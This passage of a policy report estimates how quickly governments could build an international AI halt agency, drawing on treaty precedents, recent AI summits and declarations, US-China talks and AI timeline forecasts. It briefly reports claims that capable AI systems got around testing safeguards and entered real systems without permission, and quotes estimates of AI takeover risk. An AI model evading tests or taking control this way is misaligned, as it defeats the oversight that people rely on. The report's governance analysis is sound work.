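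But Balakrishnan does not want a halt. He said it was too late to call for one, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake for the leading companies. He compared the rules he had in mind to brakes, seat belts and traffic lights, which let people drive fast in reasonable safety.

The UN's climate convention is the usual model for a framework convention on AI, and its early stages were quick. The General Assembly launched negotiations in December 1990, governments adopted the text in May 1992, and it entered into force in March 1994. However, the convention set no binding limits on emissions. Those came with the Kyoto Protocol, which took effect in February 2005, more than fourteen years after the negotiations began, and which the United States never ratified. An AI convention could follow the same course.

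### The Council of Europe's convention

Governments have already negotiated one treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states that is separate from the European Union, adopted it on 17 May 2024, about 25 months after talks began in April 2022. A committee of the Council's members negotiated the treaty with the EU and eleven other countries, including the United States, Japan and Canada. China did not take part.

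The convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU all signed that day. It needs only five ratifications to enter into force, three of them from Council of Europe members. The WHO's constitution needed 26, and the Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65. But after a year the AI convention had more than a dozen signatures and no ratifications, which suggests that a low threshold does little to speed up ratification when governments see no urgency.

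The convention would do little to support an AI halt, even where it is in force. It requires governments to ensure that AI systems respect human rights, for instance by giving people a way to challenge decisions that seriously affect them. But a halt would mainly have to control research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, and the convention exempts that work unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

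The convention also leaves many decisions to each government. A party does not have to apply it to activities that protect its national security. Each party can also choose how to cover private companies, a compromise made partly to satisfy the United States. The convention only asks each party to assess whether it needs a moratorium on certain uses of AI. Parties report to one another at a conference, which has no inspectors.

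Two years is still fast for a treaty involving this many countries. Its negotiators had a narrower task than those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, who had to design inspections and persuade countries to give up weapons. Exempting the hardest subjects must also have helped them finish sooner.

Governments have moved much more slowly on autonomous weapons. Talks began in 2014 under an existing convention on conventional weapons. In September 2026, at a New York forum co-sponsored by the institute that Aguirre heads, ministers and UN officials were still asking states to start negotiating a binding treaty at a conference due that November.

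### From Bletchley to the renamed network

In June 2023, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced an AI safety summit, which opened at Bletchley Park on 1 November. That day, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, declared that the most advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They committed to very little beyond further research and discussion.

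The G7 had worked at about the same speed. It launched the Hiroshima process in May 2023 and published a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers at the end of October.

The second summit, held in Seoul in May 2024, produced stronger commitments from companies than from governments. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese developer Zhipu, promised to define intolerable levels of risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep it below those levels. This is the closest that any of the texts since 2023 comes to a halt. But each company sets its own limits and judges whether it has reached them, and nobody can enforce the promise.

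Governments at the Seoul summit also said they would work out shared thresholds for severe risks, with proposals to follow at the next summit. That summit, in Paris in February 2025, produced a general statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that included no thresholds. About 60 countries signed it, including China, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. In September 2026 governments were again talking about what to do "when capability thresholds are crossed", still without defining them.

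The summits led to one lasting organization, a network of government institutes that test advanced AI models. The UK and the United States announced their institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit, and other governments soon followed. In Seoul they agreed to link the institutes, and the network's ten founding members (nine countries and the EU) first met in San Francisco in November 2024. China was not among them. The members compare testing methods and have tried testing a model jointly.

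The network began working within six months because it had no treaty to ratify and its members already had some staff. But it has much less power than an inspectorate. Company cooperation with the founding institutes was largely voluntary, and the network itself cannot require anyone to provide a model.

Its members later renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". The British and American institutes had removed the word from their names in 2025. The new name describes the network's work accurately enough. It would better suit a body that advised inspectors on how to test models than one that decided whether anybody could build them.

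### The Call of September 2026 and the Paris Declaration

Norway and Finland led the joint appeal of 21 September 2026, whose text and signatories are in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It says that capable AI systems have recently got around testing safeguards and entered real systems without permission. It makes three requests:

1. Companies should develop safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks.
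2. Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents.
3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution. It would set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain thresholds of capability.

The published list has 22 names, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. Aguirre counts 22 countries, perhaps because Finland's president and prime minister signed separately and the Commission's president signed too. The 20 countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States, China, France, the United Kingdom, Japan or India. The list remained open to other leaders.

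The Call binds none of its signatories and asks UN members only to "explore" an institution, which is weaker than the demand for binding government oversight that Garekar describes. It also does not specify whether that institution could order anyone to stop. An agency that can only call a meeting after a threshold is crossed would act late. MIRI's draft agreement would instead have inspectors in place before a large training run starts.

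If governments eventually build the institution, it would be reasonable to date its proposal to 21 September 2026. But the proposal that led to the WHO at least included a request for a conference within months, while the Call mentions no conference or deadline and does not specify who should write a first draft.

Campaigners wanted quicker action. Aguirre welcomed the week's appeals but said the situation required "practical solutions", and listed four for every country to adopt immediately: licences for AI companies, legal liability, a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, and a ban on local sales by companies that fail basic safety requirements. A government can do all four under its own laws, without waiting for a new international agency. The halt would have little effect in a country with no leading AI developer.

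Seven weeks after the Call, nine governments and nine companies signed a follow-up in Paris, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026). It mentions the Call, the Seoul commitments, the Hiroshima process and the Security Council meeting as part of the groundwork, but does not mention the Council of Europe's convention.

| Governments | Companies |
|---|---|
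| Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Synthesia |

The September list did not include France, Japan, Sierra Leone or the United Kingdom, so the group differed from the first one in more than size. The United States, China, Google, Meta and every Chinese company were again absent.

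The signatories agreed to develop a common framework for evaluating advanced models and to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. Developers promised to have ways to shut down the models they control, "including during training and internal use". These shutdown methods would be useful in a halt, but the declaration does not specify when a company must use them.

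The declaration repeatedly uses the word "commit", but it is a diplomatic statement with no procedure for checking compliance and no penalty for breaking it. On incident reporting, which seemed the most urgent subject after that summer's break-in, the signatories agreed to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed an international text that the US government did not join, so companies can evidently make such promises without waiting for their own government. It is less clear who would enforce the promises, since most of these companies' work takes place in the United States, outside the control of the nine governments.

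### The United States and China

American and Chinese officials held their first meeting devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, rather than AI, should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks had no second round before Biden left office.

AI was slow to return to US-China talks under Trump. Neither government's account of his May 2026 summit in Beijing explicitly mentioned competition over technology, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met China's vice-premier in New York for talks on trade and AI, as The Korea Times reported in *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI within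 the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

Xi made a state visit to Washington later that week. By the end of it, China and the US had agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to create a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports both commitments. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the smaller steps were worthwhile.

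Officials had prepared the agreement before the leaders met, so the channel took longer than five days to set up. The agreement is only a political commitment, but it was the first time since 2024 that the two governments most important to an AI halt had committed to regular talks about AI risks.

The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's foreign ministry calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general, so the talks are not specifically about systems that would surpass humans at everything, let alone about stopping them.

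Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Both points were still unclear on 17 November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. It cites a warning by Christopher LaRoche, a writer for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

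On 20 June 1963, the American and Soviet governments signed an agreement to set up the Cold War hotline, with an annex that specified the circuits and teleprinters. The line opened ten weeks later, on 30 August. By comparison, the American and Chinese governments had had more than seven weeks by 17 November and had not said publicly how their channel would work, though they may have settled more in private.

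### What came out of November

Shortly before Trump travelled to Shenzhen for a summit of Pacific leaders, Bessent said he expected the US and China to use a dialogue there to share methods for testing models and set up the direct channel for alerts (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Xi asked for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety and keep AI under human control, while Trump said the United States opposed global regulation of AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). This was the second time in two months that Trump had rejected international rules for AI, and in between he had agreed to bilateral talks with China. He seems willing to deal with Beijing directly but not through an institution with its own authority.

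The main result on AI was an understanding about its military use. Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is broader than the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. But more than a week later, Udinmwen noted that neither government had explained how it would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The understanding also applies only to military use, so it doesn't limit what companies can build.

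It is unclear whether the separate AI dialogue took place. On 24 November, five days after the leaders met, Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Caixin, 2026) still described the next round as set for that month. Abiri calls the agreement a good first step, but notes that an incident channel is only useful after something has gone wrong. He wants the two governments to discuss next what a developer must do before releasing a powerful system.

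Competition continued throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent told his interviewer that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to keep their technological lead. That aim would be hard to reconcile with a halt, which would require American companies to stop as well.

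Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. According to AsiaOne, tariffs are the main issue left over for that meeting.

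## Why some bodies took months and others decades

The table below compares how long the historical cases took, in months. It also includes two agreements with a reputation for speed, the UN Charter and the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

| Body or agreement | Proposal to adoption | Adoption to entry into force | Entry into force to first operations | Total | Longest stage |
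|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 12 | 2 | 0 | 14 | Negotiation |
| UN Charter | 20 | 4 | 3 | 27 | Negotiation |
| Intelsat, interim agreement | 24 | 0 | 7 | 31 | Negotiation |
| Yugoslavia tribunal | 3 | 0 | 35 | 38 | Reaching a first trial |
| WHO | 13–15 | 21 | 5 | 38–40 | Ratification |
| Montreal Protocol | 28 | 16 | 6 | 50 | Negotiation |
| IAEA | 35 | 9 | 53–65 | 97–109 | Reaching a first inspection |
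| OPCW | 101 | 56 | 1 | 158 | Negotiation |
| International Criminal Court | 109 | 47 | 79 | 235 | Negotiation |
| Nuclear test ban | 32 | Over 360 so far | – | Unfinished | Ratification |

The WHO row does not add up exactly because of rounding. Some rows also stretch the definitions. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has no treaty, so its second interval ends when the founders told each other they would follow the rules. The UN row runs from October 1943, when the four main Allies declared that the world needed such an organization, to the Security Council's first meeting in January 1946. The Montreal row starts with a trigger, the May 1985 report of the ozone hole, and ends when the first limits on consumption took effect. The test-ban row starts with the 1994 talks. That treaty is still not in force, though its monitoring stations have been working since 2000.

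Negotiation was the longest stage in six of the ten rows. Ratification, which usually gets blamed for slow treaties, was the longest in only two. For the IAEA and the Yugoslavia tribunal, most of the delay came after they legally existed.

### A recent shock

Chesterman (2026) argues in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that major changes to international institutions require a crisis. The League of Nations followed the First World War and the UN followed the Second, and Chesterman traces the taboo against chemical weapons to the trenches of 1914–18.

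The size of a shock may explain whether governments create a body at all, but it doesn't explain how long they take. The German army released chlorine at Ypres in April 1915, and negotiators agreed on the treaty abolishing chemical weapons 77 years later. Hiroshima was a bigger shock than India's 1974 nuclear test, but the talks after Hiroshima failed, while the nuclear suppliers who met after India's test agreed on common rules within months. The COVID-19 pandemic killed millions of people, and no state has yet been able to sign the resulting agreement.

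A shock seems to get governments to negotiate. The United States presented its draft chemical weapons treaty the month after the UN confirmed the use of mustard gas in the Iran-Iraq war. The negotiations then took eight more years, because the war had not changed American or Soviet views on inspection.

The Montreal Protocol is the best example of a shock speeding up an agreement, though the process was already under way when the shock came. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy ozone, and governments adopted a framework convention on the subject in Vienna in March 1985. Two months later, British scientists reported that the ozone layer over Antarctica was thinning severely each spring. Governments adopted the protocol 28 months after that report and 13 years after the first warning.

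### How many states took part

Trade agreements provide the best evidence here because there are so many. Moser and Rose, in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, examined 88 regional agreements. The talks lasted 28 months on average, and longer when more countries took part. *On the Path to Trade Liberalisation* advises a government in a hurry to negotiate with one country at a time.

In the table's cases, smaller groups did not consistently finish faster. About sixty states finished the WHO constitution in under five weeks, and almost 150 voted on the International Criminal Court's statute after five weeks in Rome. The Geneva conference, with only forty members, spent eight years on the American chemical weapons draft. The seven governments behind the Missile Technology Control Regime took 53 months, even though they were all allies.

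How many governments write the first full draft seems to matter more, as does whether a majority can outvote the rest. Twelve governments wrote the IAEA statute. In Rome the majority overrode the United States, while in Geneva every member had a veto.

How long negotiations take may also depend on who makes the first proposal. Simonelli (2011), in *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, studied 168 negotiations and found that when an intergovernmental organization made the first proposal, security talks ran longer and talks on other subjects ran shorter. One possible reason is that governments leave a security problem to an organization when they are not ready to deal with it themselves. The Yugoslavia tribunal is a clear exception, since the Security Council both proposed it and created it within three months.

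### The number of ratifications required

If we consider only the four large treaty bodies, the number of ratifications required seems to explain very well how long each took. The IAEA needed the fewest ratifications and got them fastest, while the OPCW needed the most and took the longest.

The pattern does not hold in a wider sample. *Number of Countries to Enter into Force*, from the intellectual property campaign group Knowledge Ecology International (KEI), lists about fifty treaties with their thresholds and dates. The last five rows below come from that list.

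| Treaty | Ratifications required | Months from adoption to entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA statute | 18 | 9 |
| WHO constitution | 26 | 21 |
| Criminal court statute | 60 | 47 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 65 | 56 |
| Landmine ban, 1997 | 40 | 17 |
| Tobacco control, 2003 | 40 | 21 |
| Climate convention, 1992 | 50 | 22 |
| Economic and social rights, 1966 | 35 | 109 |
| Classification of trademark images, 1973 | 5 | 146 |

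These five are extreme examples, but the averages also go the wrong way. Intellectual property treaties in the list needed eight ratifications on average and took a median of 3.6 years to enter into force. The others needed 22 and took a median of 1.9 years. (The list dates the landmine ban's entry into force to 2009, apparently a slip for 1999. Correcting it lowers the mean for this second group from 3.4 years to 2.9 but barely moves the median.)

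WHO took 21 months, which was about typical for a treaty despite the complaints at the time. The IAEA was unusually fast, and the chemical weapons and criminal court treaties took more than twice the median time. Part of the chemical weapons delay was deliberate, because the treaty could not take effect until two years after it opened for signature.

Drafters can set the threshold for a treaty's entry into force almost as low as they like. International Labour Organization conventions normally need just two ratifications, according to *Entry into force*, a guide by the organization's training centre (ITCILO). *Explaining Variations in Treaty Entry into Force Thresholds* (Diallo, 2014), a student paper that coded 74 treaties, found that only one of 21 human rights treaties required particular states or groups of states to ratify. Diallo argues that governments insist on demanding conditions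 when they fear that others will benefit from a treaty without joining it. If so, high thresholds go with subjects on which treaties would have been slow anyway, and the thresholds may cause less of the delay than they seem to.

Rules that require particular states to ratify can block a treaty for decades, as the test ban's list of 44 has done. But the UN Charter needed ratification by all five permanent members of the Security Council and a majority of the other 46 signatories, 29 states in all, and it was in force within four months. The Montreal Protocol needed only eleven ratifications, but from states that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled. It took effect on 1 January 1989, the earliest date its text allowed. In both cases, the states whose ratification was needed wanted the treaty.

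### Inspections, and what the great powers gave up

Governments take years to agree on inspection rules, but they can do this before or after a treaty takes effect. The chemical weapons negotiators worked out their rules before adopting the treaty, while the IAEA's members worked out theirs after its statute entered into force. This helps to explain why the long intervals in those two rows fall in different columns.

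Intrusive inspection can't fully explain why some bodies took so long, because the slowest completed body in the table is a court that inspects nothing. There is also some evidence that governments mind outside checks less than one might expect. *Treaty legalization, security interests, and ratification of multilateral disarmament treaties* (2024), which covers 1976 to 2020, finds that states were slower to join treaties with strong obligations, but faster to join those that had precise rules and delegated more power to a third party. Rivalries with other states also slowed them down.

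The distinction between obligations and checks fits the historical cases quite well. The great powers gave up very little to create WHO, the IAEA, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, Intelsat or the Yugoslavia tribunal, and the UN Charter gave them a veto. All six organizations were working within about nine years, five of them within three and a half. The chemical weapons treaty made the two superpowers destroy their stockpiles, and took 13 years. The test ban would make them give up testing for good, and it is still not in force.

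The International Criminal Court does not fit this explanation well. It took almost twenty years, even though the United States and China voted against it, stayed out, and so gave up nothing. Before 1998, governments argued a great deal about whether the court could try the great powers' soldiers, which partly supports the explanation. But that dispute had little to do with the last 79 months, because the court started with no evidence and had to build its first case.

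The Montreal Protocol is the more useful check, because the United States and the other large producers did have to give something up, and they agreed quickly. Carattini, Fankhauser and colleagues (2021), in *What does Network Analysis teach us about International Environmental Cooperation?*, note that economists have attributed the protocol's success to the rapid arrival of a cheap substitute for CFCs. The first version was also fairly mild. It required industrial countries to halve their consumption over about a decade, and gave developing countries ten years longer. Governments agreed to a complete phase-out only in 1990, when they had a better idea of the cost.

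So how quickly governments agree probably depends on how much they lose by agreeing, not on whether they have to give up anything at all. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which the three nuclear powers agreed within two months of Kennedy's speech, also suggests this, because it allowed them to go on testing underground.

### Drafts and older bodies

The conference that produced the UN Charter lasted only two months, from 25 April to 26 June 1945, but most of the design already existed, as *Research note on the UN Charter* by van der Merwe and Hadshar explains. The note took about twenty hours to produce and no specialist has reviewed it, though it relies on two detailed histories.

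Leo Pasvolsky, an official at the US State Department, began planning for a new world organization in 1939. The work stalled at the start of the war and resumed in early 1942, when a subcommittee met 45 times in nine months. Roosevelt had a preliminary draft by March 1943. By the end of 1943 the American draft already included a small council with a great-power veto, a general assembly, a secretariat and a court. British officials were working on their own plans. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and China agreed on the outline at Dumbarton Oaks in Washington in the autumn of 1944, and in San Francisco the four could veto amendments from smaller countries. The delegates there could also learn from the League of Nations, including its mistakes.

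Existing work helped in most of the other fast cases, including WHO and Intelsat.

But having a draft saves only the time needed to write one, which is often short. The Yugoslavia tribunal and the permanent criminal court both had drafts from the 1950s to work from, yet the tribunal's statute took three months and the court's took nine years. The tribunal threatened no permanent member of the Security Council, so no country with a veto had a reason to delay it.

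A time limit is another way to lower the stakes. In a random sample of agreements on different subjects, Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015), in *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, found that those without a time limit took twice as long to negotiate as those that had one or that states otherwise expected to be short. This makes sense if governments bargain harder over terms that may bind them for decades. Intelsat's interim agreement fits this pattern. But governments may also choose short agreements for easy subjects, in which case adding an expiry date to an agreement on a hard subject would save less time.

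### Treaties that states sign but do not ratify

*Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, Alva Myrdal Centre, Uppsala, April 2026) examines what happens after arms control agreements are signed, using the centre's database of 128 agreements. It measures the "ratification gap", the share of signatories that have not ratified.

A few agreements account for much of the gap. The figure was 28 per cent for the treaty banning nuclear weapons, 27 per cent for the Outer Space Treaty and 25 per cent for the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates weapons sales. It was 100 per cent for the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, but only because its negotiators made it a political agreement to avoid a vote in the US Senate.

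The team then tested whether the design of an agreement predicted the gap. They counted each agreement's verification mechanisms, checked whether it had procedures for compliance and disputes, and compared bilateral agreements with multilateral ones. None of these had a statistically significant link with the gap. If anything, agreements with more verification had a slightly smaller gap.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues infer from this result, earlier research and individual cases that domestic politics matters most. They note that a treaty needs a two-thirds majority in the US Senate, which rejected the test ban in 1999, and that President Trump decided in 2019 to "unsign" the Arms Trade Treaty. They think the obstacles in China are more often strategic calculation and bargaining between the foreign ministry, the military and other agencies. A long wait makes ratification harder, because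 a new government may not want the treaty that the old one signed.

This conclusion is plausible, but the research behind it is thin. The team had two days, at an event for about sixty professionals and students. They didn't measure domestic politics, so they couldn't test whether it explains the gap. They acknowledge that some of their figures were out of date. Current UN records show that 25 of 143 signatories have yet to ratify the Arms Trade Treaty and 21 of 95 have yet to ratify the nuclear weapons ban, gaps of about 17 and 22 per cent. Counting mechanisms is also a crude measure of intrusiveness, since three weak reporting duties would score higher than a single right to inspect any building in the country.

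Another problem with the null result is that governments usually remove provisions they cannot accept before they sign. The chemical weapons negotiators, for example, settled for managed access. An analyst who looks only at the finished treaty will see that states ratified it with intrusive inspections, but not that they had refused a stricter version. Intrusiveness could therefore cause long delays in negotiation without affecting the ratification gap.

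The UN Charter does support the emphasis on domestic politics. In 1919 Woodrow Wilson failed to get the League of Nations through the Senate. To avoid repeating this, Roosevelt and Truman gave leading Republicans major roles in the negotiations. The State Department sent more than 1.25 million people a pamphlet containing the Dumbarton Oaks proposals. The share of Americans who had heard of the proposals rose from 43 per cent in December 1944 to 60 per cent the following March. The Senate approved the Charter by 89 votes to 2 in July 1945, about a month after the signing.

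But a president's political skill at home is hard to separate from what the treaty demands. The UN Charter gave the United States a veto, which made it fairly easy for Roosevelt and Truman to win support for it.

### What larger datasets can add

*Leader ideology and state commitment to multilateral treaties* (Vignoli and Onderco, 2024) presents the largest public dataset on ratification, covering 350 treaties deposited with the UN since 1945. It estimates that a state takes about seven years to ratify a treaty, allowing for states that never ratify.

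The seven-year figure is consistent with a median of under two years for entry into force because the two measure different things. A treaty that any 40 states can bring into force only has to wait for the 40 fastest, however long the average state takes, but one that needs every state on a list has to wait for the slowest.

Democracies ratified faster than other countries. States with left-wing leaders ratified slightly faster than those with right-wing ones, though that difference disappeared after the Cold War. Rivalries with other states and a requirement to involve parliament both slowed ratification. States were quicker to ratify treaties that set up an organization. The permanent members of the Security Council ratified faster than other states, although Vignoli and Onderco had expected them to be slower.

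Of the 350 treaties behind that last finding, 74 concern transport and communications, and only 13 concern disarmament. The great powers may be quick to ratify rules on road signs and still be very slow to give up weapons, so the finding doesn't necessarily contradict the argument about what they give up.

Researchers know much less about negotiation, which was the longest stage in most rows of the table. Gilligan and Simonelli (2006) wrote that systematic work on the subject was "seriously lacking", so they introduced a dataset of 170 negotiations in *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations*.

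### Failures, start dates and modest powers

Ten cases are too few to separate six explanations, particularly when the explanations overlap. The chemical weapons treaty and the test ban both required the great powers to give something up, and both had intrusive inspections and demanding rules for entry into force. More precise dates would not show which of these caused the delay.

The table also leaves out most failures. Konken (2021), in *Choosing not to conclude*, counted every attempt by the United States and Canada to negotiate a preferential trade agreement between 1980 and 2020, and found that 46 per cent failed. The failed talks lasted at least 161 years in total. Most research on trade agreements covers only completed ones. Even Konken's count omits proposals that never led to a formal round of talks, and Konken thinks nobody could list them all.

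Some datasets accidentally exclude failures. Carattini and colleagues began with 1,998 environmental treaties and excluded 1,411 because important dates were missing. A treaty that never took effect has no date of entry into force, so this kind of filter can remove the worst delays. Such treaties are not rare; the Union of International Associations (UIA) reports that 10 of 53 inter-American treaties were still not in force in July 1984.

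The median total for the table's ten rows is about 45 months, counting the test ban as the longest. Adding four failures from the same histories raises the median to about 130 months, or nearly eleven years. Those failures are the Baruch Plan, the 1937 criminal court convention, the court statute drafted in the 1950s and the test-ban treaty that negotiators abandoned in 1961. These four aren't a fair sample either, but they show how much the median depends on which attempts one counts.

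Start dates cause a similar problem. The table dates each body from the proposal that succeeded, but nobody could have known at the time which proposal that would be. The Baruch Plan failed, but in 1946 it looked at least as serious as Eisenhower's speech did in 1953.

| Agreement | Start used above | Months to adoption | Another defensible start | Months to adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Charter | Allied declaration, 1943 | 20 | American planning, 1939 | 66–78 |
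| Montreal Protocol | Ozone hole, 1985 | 28 | First warning about CFCs, 1974 | 159 |
| Test ban | Geneva talks, 1994 | 32 | Earlier Geneva talks, 1958 | 454 |
| IAEA statute | Eisenhower's speech, 1953 | 35 | Baruch Plan, 1946 | 124 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | American draft, 1984 | 101 | Conference agenda, 1968 | 289 |
| Criminal court statute | Trinidad and Tobago, 1989 | 109 | General Assembly request, 1948 | 595 |

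Governments agreed on the test ban slightly faster than the IAEA statute if we use the first set of dates, but took more than three times as long if we use the second. All the alternative dates make the process look slower, because governments had usually tried or discussed something similar before the attempt that succeeded.

Finally, some bodies were set up quickly because they could do little. *On the Path to Trade Liberalisation* finds that trade agreements with more far-reaching provisions take longer to negotiate and to ratify, and the same seems true of international bodies. WHO had no power to inspect anyone, and the time counted for the IAEA ends with a visit to one small reactor. IAEA inspectors could not check all the declared nuclear material in a country until the 1970s, at least 17 years after Eisenhower's speech.

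## Whether any route could produce an AI halt agency in time

If AI becomes dangerous by the end of 2029, an agency created by treaty at the usual speed will arrive too late, though a small group of governments could still agree on rules in time. If the danger is ten years away, an agency could be ready in time at the pace of most of the historical cases, provided governments start soon. The answer therefore depends heavily on forecasts of AI progress, which differ by decades and have changed a lot in the past year.

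### Forecasts from 2027 to 2047

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped invent training AI on human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him as calling it "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems are in charge the way humans are now, and that not even the American president could stop them. He also gave odds for the next twelve months in an interview a few days later with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*.

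The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit best known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts AI capabilities rather than harms. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses two milestones. A company has a "superhuman AI researcher" when it would choose a research staff made up entirely of AIs over the world's best human team working without AI. A "top-expert-dominating AI" is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks.

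| Forecast | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | About 10% within a year; about 50% within three years at full speed |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence | About one in three within a year if nobody slows down |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
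| Experts cited by Scher and colleagues, 2025 | AI that can automate AI research | Median dates from 2028 to 2033 |
| AI Impacts survey of researchers, 2023 | Machines better than humans at every task | 50% by 2047 |

The later dates come from older forecasts. Scher and colleagues took the 2028–2033 range from a study led by Eli Lifland, who now expects a similar milestone in 2027. The 2023 survey is older still and predates most of the progress that alarms Christiano.

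The newest forecasts have weaknesses too. The AI Futures Project changed its view mainly because of an estimate by METR, an organization that tests AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the increase. This is weak support for such a large change, because the range is wide, the estimate covers only one company, and the cause is a guess. But Lifland and colleagues also tried several simpler extrapolations, which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

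Their forecasts moved repeatedly during 2026. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was at about 65 per cent of the pace of the AI 2027 scenario, which pointed to a takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. Because the forecasts are this unstable, it makes sense to test several deadlines.

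### Counting back from three deadlines

Suppose governments need an agency by December 2029. The IAEA's statute entered into force 44 months after Eisenhower proposed the agency. At that pace, a government would have had to propose the new agency by April 2026, eight months ago. The table shows the same calculation for other precedents and for deadlines five and ten years away.

| Precedent | Months | Latest start for December 2029 | For December 2031 | For December 2036 |
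|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group, first meeting to common rules | 9 | March 2029 | March 2031 | March 2036 |
| IAEA, proposal to entry into force | 44 | April 2026 | April 2028 | April 2033 |
| Treaty that waits four years for ratification, from adoption | 48 | December 2025 | December 2027 | December 2032 |
| The same treaty, plus the IAEA's 35 months from proposal to adoption | 83 | January 2023 | January 2025 | January 2030 |
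| IAEA, proposal to first inspection | 97–109 | November 2020 to November 2021 | November 2022 to November 2023 | November 2027 to November 2028 |
| OPCW, proposal to first inspection | 158 | October 2016 | October 2018 | October 2023 |

Only the club can still meet the 2029 deadline. An agency could meet the 2031 deadline if a government made a serious proposal by April 2028 and the agency's treaty then entered into force as quickly as the IAEA's did. But if ratification took about four years, as it did for the International Criminal Court and the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments would have to adopt a text by December 2027, and nobody has started negotiating one.

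The ten-year deadline leaves less time than it appears to. To meet it, an agency that took as long as the IAEA to carry out its first inspection would have to be proposed by November 2028. The OPCW's much more thorough inspections took so long to arrange that an agency on the same schedule would have had to start in 2023 to meet even a 2036 deadline.

The nine-month figure for the club excludes the diplomacy before its first meeting. Counting from the American proposals of November 1974 raises the total to 14 months, so a similar effort would have to start by October 2028 to meet the first deadline. Either way, this route would produce a set of rules rather than an agency.

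### Different proposals and different deadlines

In June 2023, António Guterres said he would favour an international AI agency. If that remark counts as the proposal, an agency that kept to the IAEA's schedule would come into being in February 2027. That is plainly not going to happen, which suggests the remark was closer to the vague hopes that preceded the historical proposals. If the Call of 21 September 2026 counts as the proposal instead, the agency's statute would enter into force in May 2030, five months after the first deadline, and its inspectors would start work between October 2034 and October 2035. If nobody has made a proper proposal yet, all these dates will be later.

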